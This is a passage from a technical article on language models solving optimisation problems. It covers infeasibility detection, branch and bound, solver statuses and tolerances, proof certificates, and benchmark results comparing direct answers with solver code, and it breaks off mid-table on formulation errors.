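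Errors are also harder to repair in a power grid than in delivery routing. Moving one stop to another van can fix an overloaded van, but correcting one bus (a node in the grid) can put its neighbours out of balance. Sampling eight answers wouldn't help much unless the model occasionally balanced the whole grid.

### Problems with no feasible solution

If a problem has no feasible solution, a model should say so. In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (April 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write either a solution or a statement that none exists. Their main problem was minor-embedding, a task from quantum computing in which each variable gets its own chain of connected qubits on a chip, and the chains of any two linked variables must touch. The training set had 10,000 instances, about half of them infeasible.

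| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Feasible instances (%) | Infeasible instances (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, one sample | 98.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Trained model, eight samples | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 61.2 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 77.5 | 55.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.2 too often declared problems infeasible, especially when the task was to colour the points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ. On that task it was right on 99.8% of the infeasible instances but only 5.9% of the feasible ones, so its overall accuracy of 50.4% is hardly better than always answering "infeasible". In Verma's experiments with logical formulas, several models had the opposite bias and usually failed to identify formulas that had no solution. A general-purpose model's answer about whether a problem is feasible is therefore weak evidence either way.

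Even the trained model's verdict is certain only when one of the eight samples contains a solution that passes the verifier, which proves the instance feasible. Otherwise the system takes a majority vote among the samples, which could be wrong even if all eight agree on "infeasible". A user notices a false "feasible" because it comes without a working solution, but a false "infeasible" can make someone give up on a problem that has a solution.

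Sometimes a simple count can prove infeasibility, and Wang and colleagues used such counts to label some of their training data. If each qubit has at most Δ neighbours, a chain of s qubits can touch at most

```
sΔ − 2(s − 1) = s(Δ − 2) + 2
```

qubits outside the chain, because connecting the s qubits uses at least s − 1 links, and each takes up a place at both ends. With Δ = 6, a variable linked to 14 others needs a chain of at least three qubits. If the minimum chain lengths add up to more qubits than the chip has, no embedding exists. Passing this test doesn't prove that an embedding exists, so the remaining instances went to an exact solver.

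### Repair and warm starts

A program can also try to repair an infeasible answer by projection, which replaces it with the nearest feasible solution, as with the power budgets. If the program finds that solution, the repair step alone guarantees feasibility, however bad the model's answer was. The result need not be optimal. In the workshop example, suppose the model proposes 3 desks and 2 cabinets, which is infeasible. The nearest feasible plans are 3 desks and 1 cabinet, with a profit of 19, and 2 desks and 2 cabinets, with a profit of 18. The optimal plan of 4 desks is further away.

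Projection also requires all the constraints in a form that a solver can use. With those constraints written, giving the solver the real objective is often as easy as projecting, and it produces the optimal plan. Projection is more useful when the objective is hard to write down, for example because the model's plan reflects preferences that the user described only in words.

The model's answer can also serve as a starting point, called a warm start, for a search. If the answer is feasible, an exact solver can immediately ignore any group of plans that can't beat it. A poor starting point slows the search but doesn't change what the solver can guarantee.

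Wang and colleagues used their model's infeasible answers as starting points for Feasibility Jump, a search method that changes one variable at a time to reduce the total violation. When no single change helps, it gives more weight to the constraints that are still violated. Starting from the model's answers made the search up to twice as fast as starting from scratch. Feasibility Jump is a heuristic, so its failure to find a feasible answer doesn't prove that none exists.

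## What does an external solver guarantee?

Exact solvers such as Gurobi and SCIP can prove that a solution is optimal because they compute a limit on how good any solution could be. A feasible solution that reaches that limit is optimal. The proof applies to the formulation the solver received, and in most solvers it holds only up to small numerical tolerances.

### Branch and bound

Most solvers for mixed-integer programs build on branch and bound, a method that Ailsa Land and Alison Doig devised in 1960. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* describes the standard steps, and the workshop example from the first section is small enough to show all of them. The workshop has 24 hours of labour and 6 sheets of plywood, and must choose whole numbers of desks, x, and cabinets, y, to maximise the profit 5x + 4y.

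The solver first ignores the whole-number condition and solves the remaining linear program, called the relaxation. Its best plan is (3, 1.5), with a profit of 21. Every whole-number plan is also allowed in the relaxation, so none of them can earn more than 21, which is the first bound.

Since the workshop can't make half a cabinet, y must be either at most 1 or at least 2. The solver branches, which means that it treats these two cases as separate problems and solves the relaxation of each. With y ≥ 2, the best plan is (2, 2), with a profit of 18. Both values are whole, so this case is finished, and (2, 2) becomes the incumbent, the best feasible solution so far. With y ≤ 1, the relaxation gives 3.33 desks and 1 cabinet, for a profit of 20.67. Some plan in this case might still beat 18, so the solver branches again, on x:

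```
                     best plan     profit
all plans            (3, 1.5)      21
├─ y ≥ 2             (2, 2)        18       whole
└─ y ≤ 1             (3.33, 1)     20.67
   ├─ x ≤ 3          (3, 1)        19       whole
   └─ x ≥ 4          (4, 0)        20       whole
```

The three finished cases cover every possible plan, and the best of them is (4, 0). No whole-number plan can earn more than 20.

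The method saves work by discarding cases without exploring them. If the solver had looked at x ≥ 4 first, it could have skipped x ≤ 3. The bound for y ≤ 1 is 20.67 and profits here are whole numbers, so no plan with y ≤ 1 can beat the 20 it would already have found. In a large problem, one such comparison can eliminate billions of plans. The solver also discards any case whose relaxation has no feasible solution.

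Solvers add many refinements, and Gurobi considers cutting planes probably the most important. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. Adding one eighth of the labour constraint to one quarter of the plywood constraint gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum must be too, so x + y ≤ 4. With this constraint added, the best solution of the relaxation is (4, 0), and the solver doesn't have to branch.

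### The bound as a proof

A direct answer such as "4 desks" comes with no bound, so nothing rules out a plan that earns 21.

For a linear program, the proof of a bound is simply a list of weights, one for each constraint. In the workshop's relaxation, the weights are 0.75 for labour and 0.5 for plywood:

```
0.75 × (6x + 4y ≤ 24)    gives    4.5x + 3y ≤ 18
0.50 × ( x + 2y ≤  6)    gives    0.5x +  y ≤  3
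                         sum        5x + 4y ≤ 21
```

Anyone can check this sum without knowing how the solver found the weights. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues, 2026) uses the two theorems behind it. Weak duality means that any weights of this kind give a valid bound, even if they are badly chosen. Strong duality means that if an optimal solution exists, some set of weights gives a bound equal to its value. The paper's algorithm keeps a feasible solution and a set of weights, checks both in exact arithmetic, and stops when the solution's value and the bound are as close as the user requires.

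With whole-number variables, a proof usually needs branches or cutting planes as well as weights on the original constraints. The proof can become extremely long. Some problems may have no short proof of optimality or infeasibility (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016, *Verifying Integer Programming Results*).

### What each status means

A solver returns a status along with any solution it found. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* lists 17 of them, but four cover most cases:

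| Status | What the solver has established | Workshop example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The solution is feasible and none is better, within tolerances | 4 desks, no cabinets |
| Infeasible | No values meet all the constraints | An order for 5 desks, which need 30 hours |
| Unbounded | The objective can improve without limit | A formulation without the labour and plywood limits |
| Time limit | Only a bound and the best solution so far, if there is one | A search that stops after the first branching |

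An "unbounded" status usually indicates a missing constraint. In Gurobi, it doesn't establish that a feasible solution exists. Gurobi also has a separate status for problems it has found to be either infeasible or unbounded without determining which.

If a solver stops at a time limit, its solution can still be useful because the bound limits how far it could be from the optimum. If the solver stopped after its first branching in the workshop problem, it would have a plan worth 18 and a bound of 20.67. It would report a gap of (20.67 − 18) / 18, or 14.8%, which is the worst case. The true optimum is 20, so the plan is only 10% worse than the best one.

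A large gap can come from a poor solution or a poor bound. In a log that Gurobi (2024) uses for training, the gap on a cost-minimisation problem is still 14.3% after 40 seconds. Then the solver finds a much cheaper solution and the gap almost vanishes, so the bound was already good. The solver reports this solution as optimal with a remaining gap of 0.0005%, because it was set to stop below 0.01%. On a cost of 1.2 billion, a better solution could still save up to 5,950.

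It is hard to predict which problems will hit a time limit. *Combinatorial Algorithms Used Inside a MIP Solver* (Achterberg, 2022) reports on 7,030 mixed-integer programs that Gurobi tried to solve within 10,000 seconds each. Gurobi solved one with 3.4 million variables in 70 seconds, but failed to finish one with 56 variables after examining 140 million cases. The remaining gap on the smaller problem was 0.09%, which would be good enough for most purposes.

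### Finding the conflicting constraints

When a problem is infeasible, the user needs to know which constraints conflict. Solvers can report an irreducible infeasible subsystem, which is a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, but could be if any one were dropped. In a staffing example from Gurobi, the report reduces a whole roster to three conditions: a Thursday shift needs four people, only Cathy and Ed can work it, and each can fill only one place.

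One way to find such a set is to try removing each constraint in turn. If the rest is still infeasible, the solver leaves that constraint out for good. Otherwise it puts the constraint back. Suppose a customer orders 3 desks and 2 cabinets from the workshop, which would take 26 hours and 7 sheets:

| Constraint removed | Is the rest feasible? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labour ≤ 24 | No, there is too little plywood | Leave out |
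| Plywood ≤ 6 | Yes | Keep |
| At least 3 desks | Yes | Keep |
| At least 2 cabinets | Yes | Keep |

The report therefore lists the plywood limit and the two parts of the order, but not labour, which is also 2 hours short. Fixing one conflict doesn't necessarily make the problem feasible. If the workshop buys another sheet of plywood and runs the solver again, it will get a second report, this time about labour.

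The reported set may not be the smallest either. Fischetti (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, notes that one problem can have irreducible sets of very different sizes, and that finding the smallest is NP-hard even for linear programs. With whole-number variables, finding even one irreducible set can take a long time, because each removal test requires solving a mixed-integer program.

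When constraints conflict, solvers can also look for the smallest total violation that would make the problem feasible, as the routines in Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* do. For the workshop, that total is 1, which means delivering one desk or one cabinet fewer. By default, one extra hour, one extra sheet and one missing desk all count equally, so the user should set a penalty for each. If overtime and plywood are cheap, buying both may be better than delivering less than the customer ordered.

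### Tolerances and large coefficients

Solvers compute in floating point, which stores numbers to about 16 significant digits, so they need the tolerances described in the first section. The resulting small constraint violations are usually harmless.

The standard trap involves yes-or-no decisions. Suppose z is 1 if a company opens a warehouse and 0 if it doesn't, and x is the number of units shipped from there. To prevent shipments from a closed warehouse, people often write

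```
x ≤ 1,000,000 z
```

where the million is just a number larger than x could ever be. If z is 0, x must be 0. But Gurobi counts a value within 10^-5 of a whole number as whole, so z = 0.00001 passes as zero and permits x = 10. The warehouse ships 10 units while closed. If opening it costs $50,000, the solver charges 50 cents.

Rounding z to 0 afterwards doesn't help, because x = 10 then violates the constraint by 10 units. A smaller coefficient is a better remedy. If the warehouse can never ship more than 1,000 units, x ≤ 1,000 z is enough, and z = 0.00001 permits only 0.01 units. Many solvers also accept the rule "if z = 0, then x = 0" directly. This can be more accurate, but the problem often takes longer to solve.

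Tiny violations can also add up. JuMP's *Tolerances and numerical issues*, a tutorial for an open-source modelling language, includes a linear program with 8,192 variables whose true minimum is 0.8479. The solver SCS returns a value of 0.00004 and marks the program as solved. No constraint is violated by more than about 0.00005, but 8,086 variables that should be at least zero are slightly negative, and together they make the reported minimum far too low. Tightening the tolerance from 10^-4 to 10^-6 corrects the result but takes more computing time. A verifier with the looser tolerance would have accepted the wrong answer as feasible.

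### Poor scaling

Because the tolerances are fixed, the choice of units can affect the result. Gurobi demonstrates this with a linear program that has 975 constraints. Randomly changing the units of each variable leaves the problem mathematically the same. With changes of up to a factor of 1,000, the solver still found the optimum. With factors of up to 10 million, it reported the same optimal value but warned of a violation of 839,220. With factors of up to 100 million, it stopped almost at once and wrongly reported that the problem was infeasible or unbounded.

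Gurobi and JuMP both recommend keeping the coefficients within about six orders of magnitude of each other. Measuring a budget in millions of dollars instead of dollars is often enough to achieve this.

Even with sensible units, some problems lie on the edge of feasibility. A solver may report that such a problem is infeasible even though a solution exists within its tolerances, and another solver, or the same one with different settings, may find that solution. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning*, an older manual page, states that the company can't mathematically prove that the solution its solver returns for a mixed-integer program is optimal.

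### Local solvers and heuristics

Some solvers find only local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. In a convex problem, such as any linear program, a local optimum is also the best solution overall. In a non-convex problem it may not be. Take this one:

```
maximise    (x − 1)²
subject to  0 ≤ x ≤ 3
```

A local solver that starts at x = 0.5 improves the objective by moving left and stops at x = 0 with a value of 1. The true maximum is 4, at x = 3.

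A global solver needs a bound that holds over the whole range. Here the line 1 + x lies on or above the curve between 0 and 3. The line never exceeds 4, so neither does the objective, and x = 3 is optimal because the objective equals 4 there. When the line is too far above the curve to prove that a point is optimal, the solver can split the range and draw a closer line over each part. This is called spatial branching, which Gurobi (2022) lists as its method for non-convex quadratic problems.

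The solver's status code should show which kind of answer the user has. COIN-OR, an open-source optimisation project, lists separate codes for "optimal" and "locally optimal", and for "infeasible" and "locally infeasible". A locally infeasible result means only that the solver could not find a feasible solution near where it stopped, and there may be feasible solutions elsewhere.

Heuristics provide no bound when they run on their own, so nobody knew how close Stigler's diet was to optimal until the simplex method found the optimum. Inside an exact solver, heuristics help find good incumbents early. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes how SCIP similarly uses local solvers to find feasible solutions to non-convex problems while other parts of the program compute the bound.

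### Exact solving and certificates

Since version 10, released in November 2025, SCIP has had a mode that solves mixed-integer linear programs exactly, with no tolerances. It stores the input data as fractions of whole numbers, because ordinary floating point can't represent even 0.9 exactly. To save time, the solver still does much of its work in floating point, but it rounds each result in the direction that keeps the bound valid.

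Exact solving is slower. Hojny and colleagues compared the exact and normal modes on a standard benchmark, with a limit of two hours per problem. The exact mode solved 161 problems and the normal mode 342, and the exact mode was about ten times slower. Much of the difference comes from features that the exact mode doesn't have yet. When those features were switched off in the normal mode too, the exact mode was only three to four times slower.

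An exact solver can still contain programming errors, so SCIP can also write a certificate, a file containing a proof that a separate program can check. Cheung and colleagues designed the format, called VIPR, as a list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. For the workshop, a simplified certificate could look like this:

```
Given     L:   6x + 4y ≤ 24
          P:    x + 2y ≤ 6
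          x and y are whole numbers
Solution  x = 4, y = 0, profit 20
Derived   C1:   x +  y ≤ 4.5     1/8 × L + 1/4 × P
          C2:   x +  y ≤ 4       round C1 down
          C3:  5x + 4y ≤ 20      1/2 × L + 2 × C2
```

The checker has to verify three short derivations and one feasible plan, which requires no information about how solvers work. For proofs that branch, the format also allows assumptions such as y ≤ 1. If a statement holds both under y ≤ 1 and under y ≥ 2, the certificate can drop the assumption. A proof of infeasibility has the same form but ends in a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.

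Certificates for real problems are much longer. Cheung and colleagues tested 107 instances, and on 17 of them the file reached the 10-gigabyte limit. On 39 easier instances, the average solving time rose from 23 to 48 seconds when SCIP wrote a certificate, partly because it had to use slower methods. Checking took 12 seconds. Another program then removed unneeded steps and compressed the files, which reduced their average size from 77 to 10 megabytes. For one instance, removing those steps cut the file from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes, because most of the search had gone into finding the best solution and the proof that nothing could beat it was short.

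SCIP 10's certificate doesn't cover presolve, the simplifications the solver makes before the main search, but it does confirm that the final solution is feasible for the original problem. The exact mode also handles only linear constraints and objectives. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing*, a January 2026 paper, used floating-point arithmetic because no exact solver could handle its quadratic constraints.

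Few businesses need this precision, since their data are usually less accurate than the solver's tolerances. It matters more when a single wrong answer would be serious, as in a mathematical proof or the verification of a circuit design. Fischetti gives an example from a competition for finding small sets of conflicting constraints. The official checker accepted one set as infeasible, but exact arithmetic showed that its constraints could all be satisfied at once.

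### The formulation and the real problem

All these guarantees apply to the formulation given to the solver, which may differ from the user's intended problem. Suppose a language model leaves out the workshop's plywood limit. The solver then recommends six cabinets and no desks, with a profit of 24 and the status "optimal", even though six cabinets need 12 sheets of plywood and the workshop has 6. Exact solving gives the same result. The certificate is also valid, because checking it establishes only that the result is right for the program in the file, as *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out.

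## How much does handing the computation to a solver improve results?

A capable model usually does much better when it writes code for a solver than when it works out the numbers in text, and the advantage grows with the size of the problem. In one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2's feasibility rate on hard network-flow problems rose from 0% to 100%. But a program that crashes returns no solution, so models that often write faulty code can do worse with a solver than without one.

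### Three modes on the same problems

The most direct comparison comes from OPT-Engine, the benchmark that generates problems of any chosen size. Chen and colleagues, who presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gave the same models the same problems in three modes:

- In text mode, the model formulates the problem and solves it step by step in writing, without any software.
- In calculation mode, it also writes a Python program to do calculations, but the program may not call an optimisation solver.
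- In solver mode, it writes code for Gurobi, and Gurobi computes the solution.

Three of the five authors work for Cardinal Operations, which sells the commercial solver COPT, so they have an interest in a result that favours solvers. But they ran the tests with a competitor's solver and released their code and data.

The table gives DeepSeek-V3.2's results on the hard instances. An answer counts as accurate if its reported objective value is within 0.1% of the optimum. In the network-flow problem, a company ships goods from warehouses to stores as cheaply as possible over routes with limited capacity.

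| Problem | Text, feasible / accurate (%) | Calculation, feasible / accurate (%) | Solver, feasible / accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 64.0 / 2.0 | 52.0 / 44.0 | 88.0 / 80.0 |
| Knapsack | 61.8 / 45.6 | 87.1 / 78.6 | 100.0 / 95.7 |
| Network flow | 0.0 / 0.0 | 75.0 / 75.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

The percentages imply about 50 hard instances of the travelling salesman problem, 70 of the knapsack problem and 20 of network flow. The network-flow rate of 75% therefore has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, but the differences between text answers and solver answers are mostly much larger than that.

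A solver helps least on small problems. On easy knapsack instances, DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 3 points, from 89.2% when it answered in text to 92.3% when it wrote code for Gurobi. On hard instances, it rose by 50 points. Gurobi never reached its 100-second limit, so the remaining failures came from the model's code rather than a lack of computing time. GPT-5.1 showed the same overall pattern.

The text results probably understate what DeepSeek-V3.2 can do. Chen and colleagues limited each response to 16,128 tokens, but with its reasoning mode on, the model averaged 19,403 tokens on the large NLCO instances. A higher limit might narrow the difference, especially for feasibility.

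### What the calculation mode shows about arithmetic

Doing the arithmetic in Python gave DeepSeek-V3.2 only part of the improvement that a solver gave, so arithmetic is probably not the only obstacle. This calculation mode closed 54% of the accuracy gap between text and solver on the hard travelling salesman instances, 66% on the knapsack problem and 75% on network flow.

These shares are too high as estimates of the role of arithmetic, because a Python program can do the searching as well as the sums. For the workshop that makes desks and cabinets, this short program is enough:

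```python
best = max((5*x + 4*y, x, y)
           for x in range(5) for y in range(4)
           if 6*x + 4*y <= 24 and x + 2*y <= 6)
print(best)
```

It tries 20 combinations of desks and cabinets, discards those that break a limit, and prints the optimal plan, (20, 4, 0). It doesn't use a solver, so the rules of the calculation mode allow it.

Chen and colleagues name two Python libraries that the model could use, itertools and SciPy. Itertools generates combinations and orderings. SciPy is a general scientific library, but it includes a linear-programming routine that would solve the network-flow problems exactly. The prompt forbids external solvers and gives Gurobi and PuLP as examples, so a model could easily treat SciPy's routine as allowed. Chen and colleagues don't report whether DeepSeek used it. If it did, the 75% on network flow is partly due to a solver.

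The travelling salesman results look like those of an exact but slow search. In calculation mode, 85% of the feasible answers to hard instances were accurate, compared with 3% in text. But the feasibility rate fell from 87% on easy instances to 52% on hard ones. A program that lists every tour has to check 2,520 for eight cities, about 20 million for twelve and about 44 billion for fifteen. It would find the optimum for small instances but fail to finish when given a few more cities.

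Chen and colleagues explain the decline differently. They conclude that the model can use programs for separate parts of the task but doesn't keep track of how the parts depend on each other. Their paper doesn't include the programs, so either explanation could be right. The feasibility rate was 52% in calculation mode and 64% in text, but with only 50 instances, the difference could be due to chance.

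### Textbook problems and a small model

The gains were smaller on three public benchmarks, where Chen and colleagues compared only text and solver code:

| Model | Mamo Complex, text / solver (%) | IndustryOR, text / solver (%) | OptMATH, text / solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.9 / 56.2 | 49.0 / 61.0 | 21.1 / 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.7 / 61.1 | 54.0 / 65.0 | 24.1 / 35.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 / 17.7 | 49.0 / 18.0 | 10.2 / 10.2 |
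| Qwen3-4B, trained | 39.4 / 49.8 | 55.0 / 51.0 | 25.3 / 30.7 |

The solver added 6 to 17 points for the two large models. According to the conference slides by Chen and colleagues, the problems in these benchmarks have a size of at most 20, so a solver has relatively little computation to take over. With a solver, the large models still got 35% to 65% of answers wrong, and a solver can't correct a model's misunderstanding of the problem.

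Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, did better answering in text than writing code for a solver. It also did better in text on small OPT-Engine problems, because its solver code often failed to run. Only 23% of its programs for the travelling salesman and knapsack problems ran, and 36% of those for an inventory problem. For the two large models, at least 83% of programs ran for each of these problem types. Qwen3-4B's advantage in text didn't last on larger problems, because its accuracy fell steeply as the problems grew.

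Chen and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on optimisation problems. Afterwards, almost all of its knapsack programs ran, but the rate for the other two problems was still only 38%. Solver code now beat text at every size they tested in OPT-Engine and on two of the three public benchmarks.

The untrained Qwen model's text results in the table match DeepSeek's to the first decimal place on two benchmarks. This may be a coincidence or a copying error in the paper.

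### Solver code on SCHEDBench

SCHEDBench gives a less favourable picture. Sharma and Sharma had nine of their thirteen models write solver code for 470 scheduling problems with varied wording, ran the code and checked the resulting schedules. The models had also answered the same problems directly:

| Model | Feasible, direct (%) | Feasible, solver code (%) | Median gap, direct (%) | Median gap, solver code (%) |
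|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 39.6 | 433.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.1 | 27.5 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.2 | 27.0 | 652.5 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 8.9 | 20.6 | 564.5 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23.6 | 19.4 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.7 | 14.6 | 215.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 516.9 | 176.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.6 | 1.3 | 676.4 | 205.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.2 | 0.6 | 525.1 | 3,369.2 |

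Using solver code instead of answering directly hardly changed the average feasibility rate, which went from 16.5% to 17.4%. Three models improved and six got worse. The feasible schedules were usually much better with solver code, though. GPT-5.4's direct schedules typically took more than five times as long as the best known ones or had more than five times the penalty, while its solver code typically produced schedules within about 3% of the best known. These figures are medians over different sets of instances, because the two methods solved different problems.

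The effect of solver code depended heavily on the type of problem. On job-shop instances, it raised the nine models' average feasibility rate from 9% to 46%, and GPT-5.4's rate from 0% to 100%. On nurse rosters from the INRC library, where many rules are preferences and direct answers are usually feasible, it lowered the average from 63% to 24%.

Sharma and Sharma call these experiments exploratory and don't analyse why the programs failed. One likely factor is the number of different kinds of rule. A job-shop instance averages about 700 constraints, but most repeat the same two rules, which a programmer can write once inside a loop. SCHEDBench uses 3 categories of statement to describe job-shop problems and 21 for the INRC rosters. Someone writing a roster by hand can satisfy many of those rules without thinking about them, but a coding mistake in any one can stop the program. The number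 of categories doesn't fully explain the failures, because the university timetables have only 7 and no model solved any of them with solver code.

The models also had to copy all the data from prose into code. In a job-shop problem with 100 jobs and 100 machines, this means copying 10,000 durations and 10,000 machine names. A program that reads the data from a file avoids that step.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the direct test, was not among the nine models tested with solver code. Its direct answers were feasible on 61.5% of the same 470 problems, a higher rate than any of the nine achieved with solver code. The choice of model can therefore matter more than access to a solver, but the test does not show how much GPT-5.5 would gain from one.

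### Getting the code to run

Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira measured how much of a solver's benefit is lost through coding errors in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (October 2026). They tested only solver code, so the study offers no comparison with direct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote programs for six factory and warehouse problems, ranging from a bottling line to an order-picking system with two automated vehicles and two robots. Each program had to read its data from a database.

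The programs used IBM's CP Optimizer, a constraint programming solver. Constraint programming lets the programmer state rules such as "these tasks must not overlap" directly, without translating them into inequalities.

The researchers compared a single call to the model with two setups in which the model could look up functions in the solver's documentation. In one, a single agent did all the work. In the other, one agent wrote the mathematical formulation and a second turned it into code. None of the setups could run the program and repair it. A program counted as correct if it finished without errors and found the best objective value known to the researchers. They then corrected coding errors in the failed programs, without changing the mathematics, and ran them again:

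| Setup | Correct as written (%) | Correct after code repair (%) | Tokens per program | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, no tools | 14.8 | 68.5 | 12,000 | 142 |
| One agent with documentation | 33.3 | 77.8 | 440,000 | 258 |
| Two agents with documentation | 59.3 | 77.8 | 730,000 | 370 |

With a single call, the model formulated more than two thirds of the problems correctly but produced a working program for only about one in seven. Adding documentation and a separate coding agent improved the code much more than it improved the formulations. The extra tokens are mostly documentation that the system resends to the model at every step. The researchers estimate that each program costs roughly $0.30 to $1.

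Most coding errors were minor. Only 43 of the 159 errors were calls to functions that don't exist, and 30 of those were invented commands for reading the solver's result. Another 29 errors came from importing a real function from the wrong part of the library. Of the 104 incorrect programs, 89 stopped with an error message or gave unusable output, so a user would have noticed the problem.

An agent that could run its program and read the error message would probably fix many of these errors. Many coding assistants work this way, so the 14.8% figure is a poor guide to what they can achieve. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues excluded such repairs to measure what the models could do in one attempt.

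Repairing the code brought the number of correct programs to 105 out of 108 for the four simpler warehouse problems, but to only 16 out of 54 for the two most complex. The larger of these two is also difficult for the solver. The researchers' own formulation has 3,382 variables and 3,920 constraints, and after 60 seconds there was still a gap of 84% between the solver's best schedule and its bound. Longer runs of about five minutes did not find a better schedule.

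### Large routing problems and short time limits

A solver can also do worse than a direct answer if it has too little time. The trained model from Jiang and colleagues takes about ten seconds per instance, and it outperformed Gurobi on routing problems under the same time budget. It also outperformed systems that write solver code.

If the researchers gave Gurobi a correct formulation, coding errors can't explain its result. Feasible solutions to the routing problems aren't especially hard to find either. If there is no limit on the number of vans, sending a separate van to each customer is always feasible, as long as no order exceeds a van's capacity.

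The classic savings method starts from exactly that plan. For every pair of customers i and j, it calculates how much distance a shared trip would save:

```
saving(i, j) = d(depot, i) + d(depot, j) − d(i, j)
```

If two customers are each 10 kilometres from the depot and 3 kilometres apart, separate trips take 40 kilometres and a shared trip takes 23, a saving of 17. The method merges routes in order of their savings and skips any merger that would overload a van, so it never breaks the load limit.

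On the largest delivery problems, with 70 to 100 locations, a simple algorithm called the savings method beat Jiang and colleagues' trained language model. Its average gap was 6.1%, compared with 7.2% for the model and 8.8% for the routing heuristics in Google's OR-Tools. The model did better than the savings method on smaller problems.

Gurobi has difficulty because it is given a general formulation and a short time limit. The standard formulation has a yes-or-no variable for every direct trip from one location to another, or 9,900 variables for 100 locations. It also needs constraints to rule out loops that never pass through the depot, and writing one for each group of customers produces an astronomical number. More compact versions exist, but their relaxations usually give weaker bounds, so the solver has to examine more cases.

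Gurobi can keep improving its solution with more time. Ten seconds may be a realistic limit for a dispatcher who has to reroute vans during the day. But someone planning tomorrow's deliveries can let the solver run overnight, and a ten-second comparison is little help in predicting how good the overnight solution would be.

Results also depend on the choice of solver. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues cite experiments in which constraint programming found better schedules than mixed-integer programming on medium and large job-shop problems, while mixed-integer solvers were competitive only on small ones. CP Optimizer, a constraint programming solver, has handled schedules with about a million operations. A language model could therefore write a correct formulation and still get a poor result because the solver is unsuitable.

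### Search programs written by the model

Instead of writing a formulation, a language model can write a search program for the specific problem, much like the savings method. A computer runs the program, and a verifier checks the solution. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of this with DeepSeek-V3, using a prompting method called self-guiding exploration in which the model writes heuristic programs. The table compares it with the same model's direct answers:

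| Problem | Feasible, direct (%) | Feasible, program (%) | Average gap, direct (%) | Average gap, program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 73 | 98 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| Orienteering | 50 | 93 | 46.1 | 24.5 |
| Vehicle routing with load limits | 21 | 84 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| Maximum independent set | 5 | 92 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| Minimum vertex cover | 15 | 94 | 37.2 | 3.8 |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 58 | 95 | 20.8 | 4.5 |
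| Job-shop scheduling | 52 | 87 | 103.2 | 38.6 |

Across the seven problems, the average feasibility rate rose from 39% with direct prompting to 92% with programs, even though the direct prompt included a random feasible solution that the model could have copied. But the programs took an average of 3.6 minutes, compared with 26 seconds for direct prompting, and their solutions were often poor. Jiang and colleagues explain that such algorithms depend heavily on settings that an expert would normally tune. Their trained model had average optimality gaps of 1% to 8% on the same problems.

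A search program can handle problems too large for a direct answer or a general formulation. For 1,000 customers, the savings method compares 499,500 pairs, which a computer does quickly. The standard formulation would need about a million yes-or-no variables. A language model answering directly would have to include each of the 1,000 customers in its routes exactly once.

In exchange, the user usually gives up a proof of optimality. A verifier can confirm that the routes are feasible, but a heuristic program gives no bound on how much shorter they could be.

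Some special-purpose programs do find the optimum. The knapsack problem has a well-known one that fills in a table of the best value for each capacity, adding one item at a time:

```
best(i, w) = max( best(i−1, w),  value_i + best(i−1, w − weight_i) )
```

The first term leaves item i out, and the second includes it if it fits. With 50 items and a capacity of 1,000 units, the table has about 50,000 entries, whereas there are about 10^15 possible selections. The method works when weights are whole numbers, and DeepSeek-V3.2 may have used it to solve many of the hard knapsack problems in OPT-Engine's calculation mode. It is exact, but the user has to trust that the model programmed it correctly. A verifier that checks only the weight limit would accept a suboptimal selection from a faulty program.

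A solver can restore part of the guarantee by computing a bound on how far the program's solution is from the best one. In the workshop example, a search program might return four desks, with a profit of 20. The relaxation gives an upper bound of 21 on profit, so this plan is at most 5% below the best possible. Computing the bound still requires a correct formulation, but not a complete search by the solver.

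The verifier can also be wrong. If the same model writes both the search program and the verifier, it may leave the plywood limit out of both, and a plan for six cabinets will then pass the check. The user can reduce this risk by writing the verifier separately or testing it on a few plans known to break a rule.

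## What still goes wrong when a language model writes the formulation?

When a solver chooses the numbers, a language model's mistakes are in the formulation, where they are harder to see. Suppose the workshop's cabinets now earn 6 each instead of 4, so the objective is 5x + 6y and the best plan is two desks and two cabinets, for a profit of 22. If the model leaves out the plywood limit, x + 2y ≤ 6, the solver again returns six cabinets and no desks as "optimal", now with a profit of 36, and nothing in its output shows that the workshop doesn't have enough plywood.

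### Types of formulation error

The table gives an example of each main type of error, using the original profits of 5 and 4. The right answer is four desks, with a profit of 20.

| Error | Example | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
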